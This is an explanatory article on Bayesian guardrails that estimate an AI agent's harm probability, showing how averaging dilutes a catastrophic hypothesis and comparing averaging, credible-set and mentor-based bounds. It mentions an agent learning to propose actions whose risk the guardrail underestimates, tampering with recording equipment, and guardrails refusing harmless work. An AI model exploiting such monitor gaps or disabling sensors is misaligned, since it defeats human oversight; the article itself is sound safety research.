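# How a catastrophic hypothesis is diluted when harm probabilities are averaged over many benign ones

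## How averaging over hypotheses produces a single harm probability

Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of several competing explanations of the same evidence into one. Each explanation, or hypothesis, gives its own probability for an event. The method multiplies each probability by the plausibility of its hypothesis and adds up the products. AI safety researchers have proposed using it to estimate how likely an AI system's next action is to cause harm, early enough to stop the action.

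Averaging can go wrong, or seem to, when the hypotheses disagree sharply about the danger. Suppose most of the plausibility is assigned to benign hypotheses, under which the action is practically harmless. A small share is assigned to a catastrophic hypothesis that also fits the evidence and gives the action a high probability of severe harm. The benign hypotheses dilute the catastrophic one by pulling the average down, perhaps far enough for the action to go ahead. Whether this dilution is a fault depends on what the average is for.

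### Bayes' rule

In an invented example, an engineer at a plant has to decide whether to fill a second-hand pressure tank. The tank is either sound or has a crack inside the wall. One in ten similar tanks on record had a crack, so she starts with a 10% probability that this one does. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence comes in. She then runs an ultrasonic test, and the tank passes. Sound tanks pass this test 99% of the time and cracked ones 9% of the time. These figures are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the observed result under each hypothesis.

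Bayes' rule combines the two. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

w_i = (prior_i × likelihood_i) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

The product is 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.009 for the crack and 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 for the sound tank. The total is 0.900, so the crack hypothesis now has a posterior weight of 0.009 / 0.900 = 1%, and the sound tank has the other 99%.

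The test changed the probability of a crack only because of the gap between 99% and 9%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a confirmed prediction raises a hypothesis's probability when the observation was more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals. If cracked and sound tanks passed equally often, the probability of a crack would stay at 10% even after a hundred tests. The paper therefore recommends that an automated scientist pick experiments whose outcomes have very different probabilities under the competing hypotheses.

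The tank's prior came from records, but there are no such records for hypotheses about how the world at large works. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases the prior on simplicity instead. The paper proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In its prior, the probability of a hypothesis falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down, so ten extra bits divide the probability by 1,024. The paper presents this as reassuring, because a hypothesis with a hidden agenda written into it would be longer and would therefore start with a much lower probability.

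The discount applies to any hypothesis that takes longer to state, though, including one that describes a real but complicated danger. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one ends up with a posterior weight just under 0.1%, even though no observation has counted against it. A low weight can therefore mean either that the evidence counts against a hypothesis (as with the tank, up to a point) or only that its prior was low.

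### The average, and the case for it

Each hypothesis also gives a probability of harm, p_i. The averaged harm probability is the sum of weight times harm probability over all of them:

averaged harm probability = w_1·p_1 + w_2·p_2 + …

Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive probability of harm. Suppose that filling the tank to working pressure bursts a cracked tank with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.0001. If the probability of a crack is 0.01 after the test, the average is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0091, or 0.91%, down from about 9% before the test. The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The tank can be cracked and burst, or sound and burst, and the probabilities of these two cases add up to the total probability of a burst.

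With millions of hypotheses nobody can write out the sum. Bengio and colleagues propose to train a neural network that approximates it.

Their argument for averaging starts from the alternative of picking one explanation. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well and one of them predicts that an action is harmful. The usual training methods reward a learner only for fitting the data, so it can put all its belief in either explanation without penalty. If it happens to settle on the benign one, it will report a negligible risk with full confidence. With the tank's figures, such a learner reports either 0.9 or 0.0001, depending on which explanation it happened to settle on in training. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 0.45, which is above any sensible limit on risk.

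The paper applies the same reasoning to instructions. Averaging over the plausible readings of a safety rule keeps all of them in the system's estimate, so the system doesn't rely on a single reading that may contain a loophole.

This is a good argument against committing early, because it shows that the dangerous explanation stays in the sum. It doesn't establish how much that explanation adds. The example with two equally good explanations is the most favorable possible, because the dangerous one has half of the total weight.

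### When a guardrail lets the danger through

A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to do this for other AI systems, including ones that pursue goals and that nobody fully trusts. The output of a simpler system with a narrower range of behaviour might replace a rejected action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls the version that uses the average the "posterior predictive guardrail". It rejects an action when the averaged harm probability is above a threshold C.

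Now put a weight w on a hypothesis that predicts harm with probability p_c, and let everything else predict harm with probability p_b. The guardrail passes the action when

w·p_c + (1 − w)·p_b < C

For the tank, the catastrophic hypothesis has a weight w of 1% and a harm probability p_c of 0.9, while the harm probability p_b under the benign hypotheses is 0.0001. The average is 0.91%, which is below the threshold C of 1%. The engineer is therefore allowed to fill the tank, even though it has a 90% chance of bursting under a hypothesis she has not ruled out.

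Solving the inequality for w shows that dilution lets the action pass whenever w is below (C − p_b)/(p_c − p_b), which is 1.1% here. A hypothesis that predicted harm with probability 0.3 would need a weight of about 3.3% before the guardrail blocked the action. A hypothesis can never add more to the average than its own weight, even if it predicts harm with certainty. So if its weight is well below C and the other hypotheses are benign, the guardrail behaves as if the hypothesis were not there.

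The Scientist AI paper is less definite than this about what its guardrail should do. In one passage, it describes rejecting actions that are dangerous under only some "sufficiently plausible" interpretations of a safety rule. Under a plain average, "sufficiently plausible" means having a weight above the critical value just computed. In another passage, the guardrail may raise a warning either when the probability crosses the threshold or when harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation. The second condition doesn't involve averaging, and it would stop the engineer if a 1% chance of a crack counts as plausible.

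Lowering C would block this tank, and 1% is a strange threshold for severe harms. Any threshold between 0.01% and 0.91% would block it and still pass tanks known for certain to be sound. A threshold below 0.01% would reject those as well, because p_b alone exceeds it. The background risk therefore limits how far the threshold can usefully be lowered, and a catastrophic hypothesis with a small enough weight will always contribute less than that limit to the averaged harm probability.

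Measuring risk relative to doing nothing helps somewhat. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the Scientist AI proposal, describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. Suppose the plant has a background risk of 0.0001 whether or not anyone fills the tank. Filling it multiplies the odds of harm by about 92, a rise of 4.5 in log-odds, so a limit of 3 would block the action. It would keep doing so until the weight of the crack hypothesis fell to about 0.2%. Below that weight the action passes again, because the harm probability being compared is still an average. The paper also warns that many releases, each acceptable alone, could add up to a larger risk over a whole deployment,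 so a limit on single actions does not by itself limit the total risk.

### How much an average can hide

Dilution has a limit, and the weighted sum is enough to derive it. Pick any level of harm probability q, and let W be the total weight on hypotheses that predict harm with probability q or more. Every term in the average is zero or positive, so dropping all the other hypotheses can only make the sum smaller. Each term that remains is at least q times its weight. The average is therefore at least q·W, and dividing by q gives

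W ≤ average / q

This is a case of Markov's inequality, an elementary result in probability theory. If an action has passed a guardrail with C at 1%, then hypotheses that predict harm with probability 0.9 or more hold less than 1.2% of the weight between them. Those that predict it with probability 0.5 or more hold less than 2%, and for 0.1 or more the ceiling is 10%. (As q comes down towards 1% the ceiling rises to 100% and stops being informative, which is one sign that very different beliefs can share an average.)

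The average harm probability can be low only if catastrophic hypotheses have little weight. If a system gave 30% of its weight to a hypothesis predicting harm with probability 0.9, its average would be at least 27%, no matter how many benign hypotheses it also considered.

One could object to the result in two ways. The first objection is that a 1% belief in disaster is already too high to go ahead, which is a complaint about the threshold C or about applying a threshold to the average at all. The second is that the catastrophic hypothesis should have had more weight than 1%. A better prior, or a test on which the hypotheses disagree, would address this better than lowering C. If the tank passed a second, independent test with the same error rates, the weight on the crack hypothesis would fall to about 0.09%, and far fewer people would mind filling the tank.

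### A credence and a bound

Much of the disagreement about averaging comes from asking one number to do two jobs.

The first use of the averaged harm probability is as a credence, a degree of belief that fits the evidence, and it can work very well as one. Among 10,000 tanks like the engineer's, 1,000 would have cracks, and 90 of those would pass the test. Of the 9,000 sound tanks, 8,910 would pass, for a total of 9,000 passes. If the plant filled all the tanks that passed, about 81 cracked tanks and perhaps one sound tank would burst. That is 82 in 9,000, or 0.91%, which matches the averaged harm probability exactly.

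The engineer's estimate was right because the prior was right. If the dealer had been clearing out his worst stock and half of the tanks had cracks, 7.5% of those that passed the test would burst, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of eight. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that the posterior they want a system to report, though honest in the sense that no goal distorts it, can still be mistaken if there is too little data, the prior is bad or the set of hypotheses is wrong.

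The average is also meant to be an upper bound on the harm probability under the true hypothesis, but it can fail at this even when the prior is perfect. For the 90 cracked tanks that passed, the probability of a burst was 0.9, about 99 times the figure the guardrail compared with its threshold. An average of unequal numbers is lower than the largest of them, so whenever the hypotheses disagree and the most pessimistic one is true, the average understates the danger. Bengio raised this case in *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, the announcement of a seminar talk, when he asked what could go wrong with a perfect posterior if the true theory is in the minority in predicting harm.

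The safety argument in the 2026 paper concerns credences. Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to measure a deployed system's danger as what one could reasonably anticipate from the available information, and they distinguish this from the unknown process that actually generates events. They explicitly leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, which is the question that matters for a tank with an undetected crack.

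The average also gives an upper bound on the harm probability under the true hypothesis. That hypothesis contributes its weight times its harm probability to the average, so its harm probability is at most the average divided by its weight. The bound is looser when the weight is smaller. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, but the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a lower bound on its weight. If the truth is among the hypotheses and has a prior above zero (an assumption called realizability), then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior weight never drops below δ times its prior.

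In the tank example, if the crack is real, its prior was 10%, and with δ at 5% the floor is 0.5%. Dividing 0.0091 by 0.005 gives a bound of 1.8, which is true but useless because no probability exceeds 1. The paper acknowledges the same weakness in a closely related bound of its own and prefers a cautious rule, which replaces the average with the highest harm probability among the hypotheses that are still credible.

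## One dissenter on a committee of equally credible experts

Bengio and colleagues introduce their cautious rule by imagining a committee of wise people. Each member has a hypothesis about how the world works, and all the hypotheses fit the available data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee has to decide whether an action is safe, so each member states the probability that it will cause harm.

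Averaging the answers gives each expert an equal vote. Suppose 99 of the committee's 100 members put the probability of harm at 0.0001 and the other puts it at 0.9. The average is about 0.91%, the same as for the engineer's tank, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold again passes an action that may have a 90% chance of causing harm.

The paper describes this as a case where the correct member is in the minority. The guardrail fails only if that minority is very small, because it averages the members' probabilities instead of taking a majority vote. With two dissenters, the average rises to 1.8% and the guardrail blocks the action, even though 98 members consider it harmless. At a threshold of 10%, twelve dissenters would be enough to block it.

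The simplest remedy is to use only the most pessimistic member's estimate. Since the member who is right sits on the committee, the highest of the 100 probabilities can't be lower than the correct one. This bound holds with certainty and doesn't need weights. But it gives every member a veto, including any whose hypothesis the data have nearly ruled out. Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues prove three bounds that take the weights into account without diluting the dissenter's warning.

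### Multiplying weight by harm

One approach is to multiply each hypothesis's posterior weight by its harm probability and pick the hypothesis with the largest product. The guardrail then compares that hypothesis's unweighted harm probability with a threshold. On the committee, the dissenter's product is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and each other expert's is 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001. The rule therefore picks the dissenter, and the guardrail compares 0.9 with the threshold.

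By Proposition 3.3 in the paper, this figure is an upper bound on the true harm probability once there is enough data. The result requires that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two hypotheses predict the same distribution, and that the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. Under these conditions the posterior weight concentrates on the true hypothesis, so from some point on it outweighs every other hypothesis.

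Let w and p be the weight and harm probability of the hypothesis the rule picked, and let w\* and p\* be those of the true hypothesis. The rule picked the largest product, so w·p ≥ w\*·p\*. The true hypothesis has the largest weight, so w\*·p ≥ w·p. Therefore w\*·p ≥ w\*·p\*, and dividing by w\* gives p ≥ p\*.

The bound can fail before the true hypothesis takes the lead. Suppose one member's weight has grown to 0.90 and that member puts the probability of harm at 0.02. The dissenter, who puts it at 0.90, still has a weight of 0.01, and the other 98 members share the remaining 0.09 and put it at 0.0001. The leader's product is 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018, which exceeds the dissenter's 0.009, so the rule gives 2% even though the true probability is 90% if the dissenter is right.

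The plain average does slightly better in this case. It is 2.7%, so with a threshold of 2.5%, a guardrail that uses the average would block the action, while the supposedly more cautious rule would allow it.

More data would fix the problem in this example fairly soon, provided the two members predict different observations. The evidence only has to double the dissenter's odds against the leader. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth rises on average by a constant amount per observation. That amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two hypotheses' predictions are. Doubling the odds takes about 70 observations on average if the divergence is 0.01, and about 7,000 if it is 0.0001.

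The proposition establishes that the bound holds after some point, but we can't tell when that point has passed without knowing which hypothesis is true.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. An AI system's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent draws from a fixed distribution. The paper itself calls the assumption unrealistic and prefers bounds that don't need it.

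### A floor under the weight of the truth

If the data are not independent, the posterior weight may not concentrate on the true hypothesis. But the earlier lower bound still holds, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never drops below δ times its prior. Both remaining bounds depend on this lower bound.

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the weight of the true hypothesis. After each new observation, Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the ratio of the observation's probability under the true hypothesis to its weighted average probability under all the hypotheses, and so divides W by the same ratio.

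Suppose the true hypothesis gives the next test a 20% chance of a positive result, while the average over all the hypotheses is 50%. A positive result multiplies W by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and a negative one multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Because the hypothesis is true, a positive result occurs 20% of the time, so the expected factor is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. The true probabilities cancel like this for any observation, so W never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

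Under Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, a supermartingale that cannot be negative has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1/k chance of reaching k times what the buyer paid, the buyer could plan to sell at that point and profit on average.

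Each committee member has a prior of 0.01, so W starts at 100 for the member who is right. With δ at 0.05, the chance that W ever reaches 2,000 is at most 5%. This member's weight therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying above 1/2,000, or 0.0005, however long the data keep coming. The 5% covers all times together, so the bound still holds if a guardrail checks the weights a million times.

The paper gives an example showing that no higher floor holds in general. The true hypothesis assigns the first observation a probability of only δ, a rival assigns it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. That observation therefore occurs with probability δ. If it does occur, and the true hypothesis started with a small prior, its weight falls to roughly δ times that prior, and no later observation can restore it.

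For the tank, dividing the average by this floor gave a bound on harm. Proposition 4.3 divides the largest product instead, which works because the true hypothesis's own product can't exceed the largest one:

true harm probability ≤ (largest weight × harm) / (δ × prior of the true hypothesis)

With δ at 0.05 and a prior of 0.01, the divisor is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Dividing the largest product, the dissenter's 0.009, by this gives 18, which is even less useful than the 1.8 for the tank.

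The guardrail can also block an action that every member considers harmless. Suppose all 100 members have equal weights and put the probability of harm at 0.0001. The largest product of weight and harm probability is 0.000001 and the bound is 0.2%, which passes a threshold of 1%. If the evidence then favours one member until it has nearly all the weight, the largest product rises to almost 0.0001 and the bound to almost 20%, so the guardrail blocks the action even though no member's estimate of harm has changed. The bound rises because its numerator grows with the leading member's weight, while its divisor stays fixed at the lowest weight the truth might ever have.

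### The credible set

The cautious rule avoids this by using the weights only to decide which hypotheses count. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda devised this way of selecting hypotheses in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) for a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator, and Bengio and colleagues adapted it to harm probabilities.

Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, heaviest first, and keep a running total of the weights. A hypothesis belongs to the credible set if its weight is at least alpha times the running total up to and including itself:

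weight_n ≥ α × (weight_1 + … + weight_n)

The heaviest hypothesis always qualifies, and lowering alpha lets in more of the others. The running total never exceeds 1, so every hypothesis with a weight of alpha or more is in the set. The set is always finite, even if there are infinitely many hypotheses to choose from. (How the weight is divided matters too, so near-copies of a single hypothesis can affect which others qualify.)

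Proposition 4.4 requires alpha to be smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below that product, so the true hypothesis is in the credible set at every moment. By Proposition 4.5, the highest harm probability in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

On the committee, alpha has to be below 0.0005, so this example uses 0.0004. When all the weights are equal, even the last member in the ranking has 1% of the running total, so all 100 qualify and the rule returns 0.9. When the leader has a weight of 0.90, the dissenter ranks second with 0.01 out of a running total of 0.91, or about 1.1%. This is also far above alpha, so the rule still returns 0.9. The leader's weight can't exclude the dissenter the way it did when the rule compared products.

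Setting alpha too high would bring the problem back. At an alpha of 0.02, only 50 of the equally credible members would qualify. The order among equals is arbitrary, so the dissenter could easily be one of the 50 left out. The proposition doesn't rule this out, because alpha is larger than the prior of the member who is right.

The comparison with alpha can keep a dissenter whom an older design would exclude. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable hypotheses, adding hypotheses until they cover a fixed share of the total weight, such as 95%. If one committee member had a weight of 0.96, that set would contain only that member and exclude the dissenter, whose weight is still 0.01. The credible set with alpha at 0.0004 would include both.

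The cautious rule also helps with a disagreement about what counts as harm, which data may never resolve. Bengio and colleagues consider one hypothesis that defines harm as something bad happening and another that defines it as the recording equipment registering something bad. As long as the equipment works, both predict the same records, so the ratio of their weights stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the second has the higher prior, an average may barely reflect the danger of an action that disables the equipment. With a small enough alpha, the credible set very probably contains both hypotheses until the equipment first fails. If the first hypothesis classes tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

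According to the paper, approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, because the guardrail has to search for the most pessimistic credible hypothesis every time the agent proposes an action. A neural network could be trained to do the search, but its errors might be dangerous, since the agent could learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Complete hypotheses about the world are also too large to handle, and the paper leaves open whether similar bounds could work with partial ones, such as the explanations people give each other of what could go wrong.

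### When nobody on the committee is right

All of these bounds assume realizability, which for the committee means that one of the members is right. If every member is wrong, the highest harm probability any of them gives may still exceed the true probability, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

Bengio and colleagues give an example with a coin. Under one hypothesis, it lands heads with some probability p above one half, and under the other, with probability 1 − p. The two hypotheses start with equal weights. The coin is actually fair, but that possibility has a prior of zero. If p is 0.6, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. As the flips continue, each hypothesis comes close to certainty infinitely many times, but its weight always falls again.

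After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the gap between heads and tails is typically around 30, which gives odds of roughly 200,000 to 1 for one false hypothesis over the other. If only one of the two also implied that an action is dangerous, a credible set with alpha at 0.0004 would contain only the hypothesis that was ahead at the time, and the guardrail's verdict would depend on when the check was run.

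A statistician looking at the same 1,000 tosses would see that about half were heads and that neither hypothesis fits. The posterior weights can't show this because they only compare the hypotheses with each other. So observations can sometimes refute realizability, but they can't confirm it, since a set of hypotheses might predict every past observation well and still be wrong about the harm from something nobody has tried.

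*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft, goes further and calls the guarantee circular. To establish realizability, it argues, one would have to verify that the system's picture of the world is adequate wherever harm is at stake, and a way to verify that would make the guarantee unnecessary. The discussion site LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models, but the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the researchers who developed the method concede much of it. Cohen and colleagues name realizability as one of the main weaknesses of their results and consider it infeasible in many contexts, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

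The draft also claims that nothing is left when the assumption fails, which is slightly too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the weight still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. However, these are closest in what they predict about the observations, and they can be badly wrong about harm.

Another answer is to make the committee enormous. Cohen and Hutter point out that the set of all world-models a computer could in principle simulate is large enough to make the assumption innocuous. Their idealised agent can use a set this large because it has unlimited computing power. Even then, most members start with almost no probability, because the priors must sum to one. Under the simplicity prior of the Scientist AI proposal, a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down starts at around 10⁻³⁰. Even for such a short description of the world, alpha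 would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². With alpha that low, almost any hypothesis that the data have not flatly contradicted would have a veto.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that data can soften this problem if one collects observations first and treats the resulting posterior as a new prior. If many hypotheses clearly disagree with the truth about those observations, the true hypothesis gains weight quickly and a much larger alpha is enough. But whoever sets alpha still has to estimate the weight of a hypothesis that nobody can identify, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance on this.

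One co-author of the harm paper agrees that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian posterior, which the proofs take for granted. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), a post introducing Bengio's summary on an AI safety forum, this co-author describes the goal as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to a formal proof of safety.

### What a veto costs

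If the committee's weights are right, the dissenter is wrong 99 times out of 100, and refusing 100 such actions prevents about 0.9 harmful outcomes. That is well worth doing if the harm is the loss of a city, but not if it is a broken window. The cautious rule refuses in both cases unless someone raises the threshold.

The problem gets worse when different members object to different things. Suppose there are 100 possible actions, and each of the 100 members assigns a harm probability of 0.9 to a different one and considers the rest practically safe. Whichever member is right, 99 of the actions are safe. The cautious rule forbids all 100 because each has one objector. An averaging guardrail with a 1% threshold makes the opposite error and permits all 100, because the average harm probability of each is 0.91%. If an agent carried them all out at once, the chance of harm would be about 90%.

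Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They write that some simple hypotheses might fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still class harmless actions as harmful. They ask whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it, and whether anyone can bound how much the refusals would hamper the agent. In their own small experiment, a very low alpha made the guardrail reject almost everything. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 finding that always planning for the worst possible outcome did a learning agent more harm than good.

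Bengio and colleagues consider a mentor, a person or trusted program that demonstrates harmless behaviour, to be a plausible remedy. Suppose the mentor carries out the disputed action and nothing bad happens. The dissenter gave this outcome a probability of only 0.1, so their weight falls from 1% to about 0.1%. A second safe demonstration reduces it to about 0.01%, below an alpha of 0.0004, and the dissenter can no longer veto the action. If the dissenter was right, the mentor ran a 90% risk of causing the harm each time. For an irreversible catastrophe, the mentor would need some other reason to believe that the action is safe.

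Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model of the demonstrator gives it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to choose. In a toy example, it stood in for a travel agent recommending restaurants to three demanding clients, with about half a million models of how she might choose and alpha set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of about 12,000 requests each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

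So a tiny alpha doesn't have to paralyse a system, but the conditions here were favourable. One of the half-million models was correct, the models differed about everyday choices, and the travel agent was always available. The paper's theorem guarantees far less than the example achieved. It limits only the expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, so the imitator may keep asking forever, though ever more rarely. This limit grows with the inverse cube of alpha, and with the committee's numbers it is at least tens of trillions.

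Cohen and Hutter prove that a reward-seeking agent defers to a mentor less and less often, while its performance comes to at least match the mentor's. With enough pessimism, the agent is also very unlikely to be the first to cause any event from a broad class that its designers need not list in advance, though the mentor may still cause one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) continues this line of work with an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimisation risky. Its average shortfall per step, compared with the best available mentor, shrinks towards zero. The paper leaves for later work a version that a computer could run and ways to stop the agent from creating unsafe successors.

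## Two sets of beliefs with the same average

A committee in which one member assigns a high probability of harm and the rest assign almost none can have the same average as a committee whose members all assign a small probability. A guardrail that uses only the average treats the two committees alike.

In the simplest example, every hypothesis in belief set A gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm. In set B, a catastrophic hypothesis with 1% of the weight predicts that the action will definitely cause harm, and benign hypotheses with the other 99% predict that it will cause none. The average probability of harm is 1% in both sets.

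*Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015), a survey of decision-making when the right probabilities are unknown, describes a similar pair of sets. One set contains two models, each of which assigns a probability of 100% to a different outcome. The other contains many models that all assign each outcome a probability near 50%. Averaged with uniform weights, both sets give each outcome a probability of 50%.

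### A single action

For a single action, A and B both give harm a probability of 0.01. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, the variance of the outcome is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in both.

One might expect the variance to be larger in B, where the hypotheses disagree so sharply. But the total has two parts, the average variance within each hypothesis and the variance of the predictions across hypotheses. In A, the first part is 0.0099 and the second is zero. In B, each hypothesis is certain of the outcome, so the first part is zero, and the second is

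0.01 × (1 − 0.01)² + 0.99 × (0 − 0.01)² = 0.0099

The parts always add up to the same total, because the variance of a yes-or-no event depends only on its probability.

Bets on a single action can't distinguish A from B either. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) argues that, for any single event, a rational bettor who is unsure of the probability behaves just like one who holds the equivalent single probability. A bet that pays $100 if the action causes harm is worth $1 in both cases. A bet that pays $100 only if two actions both cause harm does distinguish them. It is worth 1 cent in A and $1 in B, where the second harm is certain once the first has happened.

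### Many actions and many copies

Suppose an agent carries out 100 such actions. In A, each action has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, so the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In B, it is still 1%, because either all the actions cause harm or none do. The expected number of harms is 1 in both.

So B, which looks like the more alarming set of beliefs, is much the safer one if a single harm would end everything.

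The comparison reverses when many harms at once are far worse than the same number spread out. Suppose a company deploys 10,000 copies of a system and each takes the action once. Under A, about 100 copies will fail, and very probably between 70 and 130. Under B, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all 10,000 will. Society might absorb 100 failures but not survive 10,000, although the expected number is 100 under both sets of beliefs.

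*The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities* (Myers, 1993) explains the difference with a cave full of urns. If someone fetches a new urn for every draw, only the average mix of balls matters. If they fetch one urn and keep it, every draw depends on which urn it was. Myers simulated 10,000 runs of 100 trials in which the chance of success was either 25% or 75%, with equal probability. Each success added a point and each failure subtracted one. When the chance was picked afresh for every trial, the scores clustered around zero, as they would with a known chance of 50%. When it was picked once per run, the scores split into two groups, around +50 and −50.

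The first arrangement can occur in practice, although Myers dismisses it as unrealistic because real probabilities don't keep changing between trials. A plant that fills 9,000 different second-hand tanks in effect uses a new urn for each tank, which is why about 82 of them burst. Filling one tank 9,000 times would be different, and so is running 10,000 copies of one AI system, because the copies share any flaw in the original.

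### What a trial or a test is worth

After one safe trial, the harm probability in A is still 1%, because every hypothesis predicted that result equally well. In B it falls to zero. A harmful trial also leaves A at 1%, but it raises B to 100%. (The safe trial settles the matter in B only because the catastrophic hypothesis predicts harm at once. One that put the harm at some unknown later step could survive many safe trials.)

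Between these extremes, how much an accident changes the estimate depends on the spread of the beliefs. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) finds that one failure in a group of nuclear power plants thought to be reliable can greatly increase the probability of a second. After one accident, the probability of another is the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is the probability of harm under each hypothesis. In a third set of beliefs, C, a tenth of the weight is on a harm probability of 10% and the rest is on zero. The average is again 1%, and the average of p² is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so one accident raises the harm probability from 1% to 10%.

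A test that shows which hypothesis is true, without trying the action, can be worth a lot in B. Suppose the action brings in $20,000 and the harm would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 in both A and B, so going ahead gains $10,000 on average. In B, a perfect test would let the owner go ahead in the 99% of cases where the action is safe and stop in the rest. This raises the expected gain to $19,800, so the test is worth up to $9,800. In A, such a test is worth nothing, because the risk is 1% whichever hypothesis is true.

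Howard proves that knowing the outcome in advance is always worth at least as much as knowing the right probability. In B the two are worth the same. In A, knowing the outcome would also save the owner $9,800, but knowing which hypothesis is true would save nothing.

Whether a real situation resembles A or B can depend on the available instruments. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, as uncertainty that an experiment can reduce. If one tank in a hundred has a crack that will make it burst, and no instrument can detect the crack, an engineer may as well treat every tank as having a 1% chance of bursting. Once someone builds a scanner that finds cracks, she has two hypotheses to test for each tank, that its wall is cracked or that it is sound, and a reason to pay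 for the scan.

### Measuring the disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the predictions across hypotheses, weighted by plausibility. As calculated above, it is zero in A and 0.0099 in B.

Mutual information is another. It measures how much knowing the true hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) writes it as a difference between two entropies:

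mutual information = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of each hypothesis's prediction

Entropy is zero for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. For a harm probability of 1% it is

−0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

In A, both terms are 0.081 bits, so the mutual information is zero. In B, each hypothesis is certain of the outcome, so the second term is zero and the mutual information is 0.081 bits. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on agents that explore where their knowledge is poor, shows that variance and mutual information are two cases of one formula: a function of the averaged prediction, minus the average of that function over the individual predictions.

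Researchers disagree about how far to trust mutual information. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out that the measure captures lack of knowledge only if the prior and the likelihoods are well specified. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) find incoherencies in the measure and question whether total uncertainty divides neatly into chance and ignorance.

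Both measures have a more basic flaw for detecting catastrophic hypotheses, because they are also weighted averages that benign hypotheses can dilute. If the catastrophic hypothesis in B had a weight of 0.1% instead of 1%, the variance would fall to about 0.001 and the mutual information to 0.011 bits. By contrast, two equally plausible hypotheses that predict harm with probabilities of 40% and 60% give a variance of 0.01, slightly more than B's, even though the action is very dangerous under both.

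Dividing the variance by average × (1 − average), its largest possible value for a given average, removes the dilution. The result is 0 in A, 1 in B and 0.04 for the 40% and 60% pair. However, the ratio is still 1 in B even if the catastrophic hypothesis has a weight of one in a trillion, so it doesn't show whether the disagreement is worth acting on.

The weight above a given level of harm q is easier to interpret. For the three sets of beliefs, the measures come out as follows:

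| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged harm probability | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Variance of predictions | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0009 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.081 | 0.034 |
| Weight on harm probabilities of 5% or more | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| Weight on harm probabilities of 50% or more | 0 | 1% | 0 |

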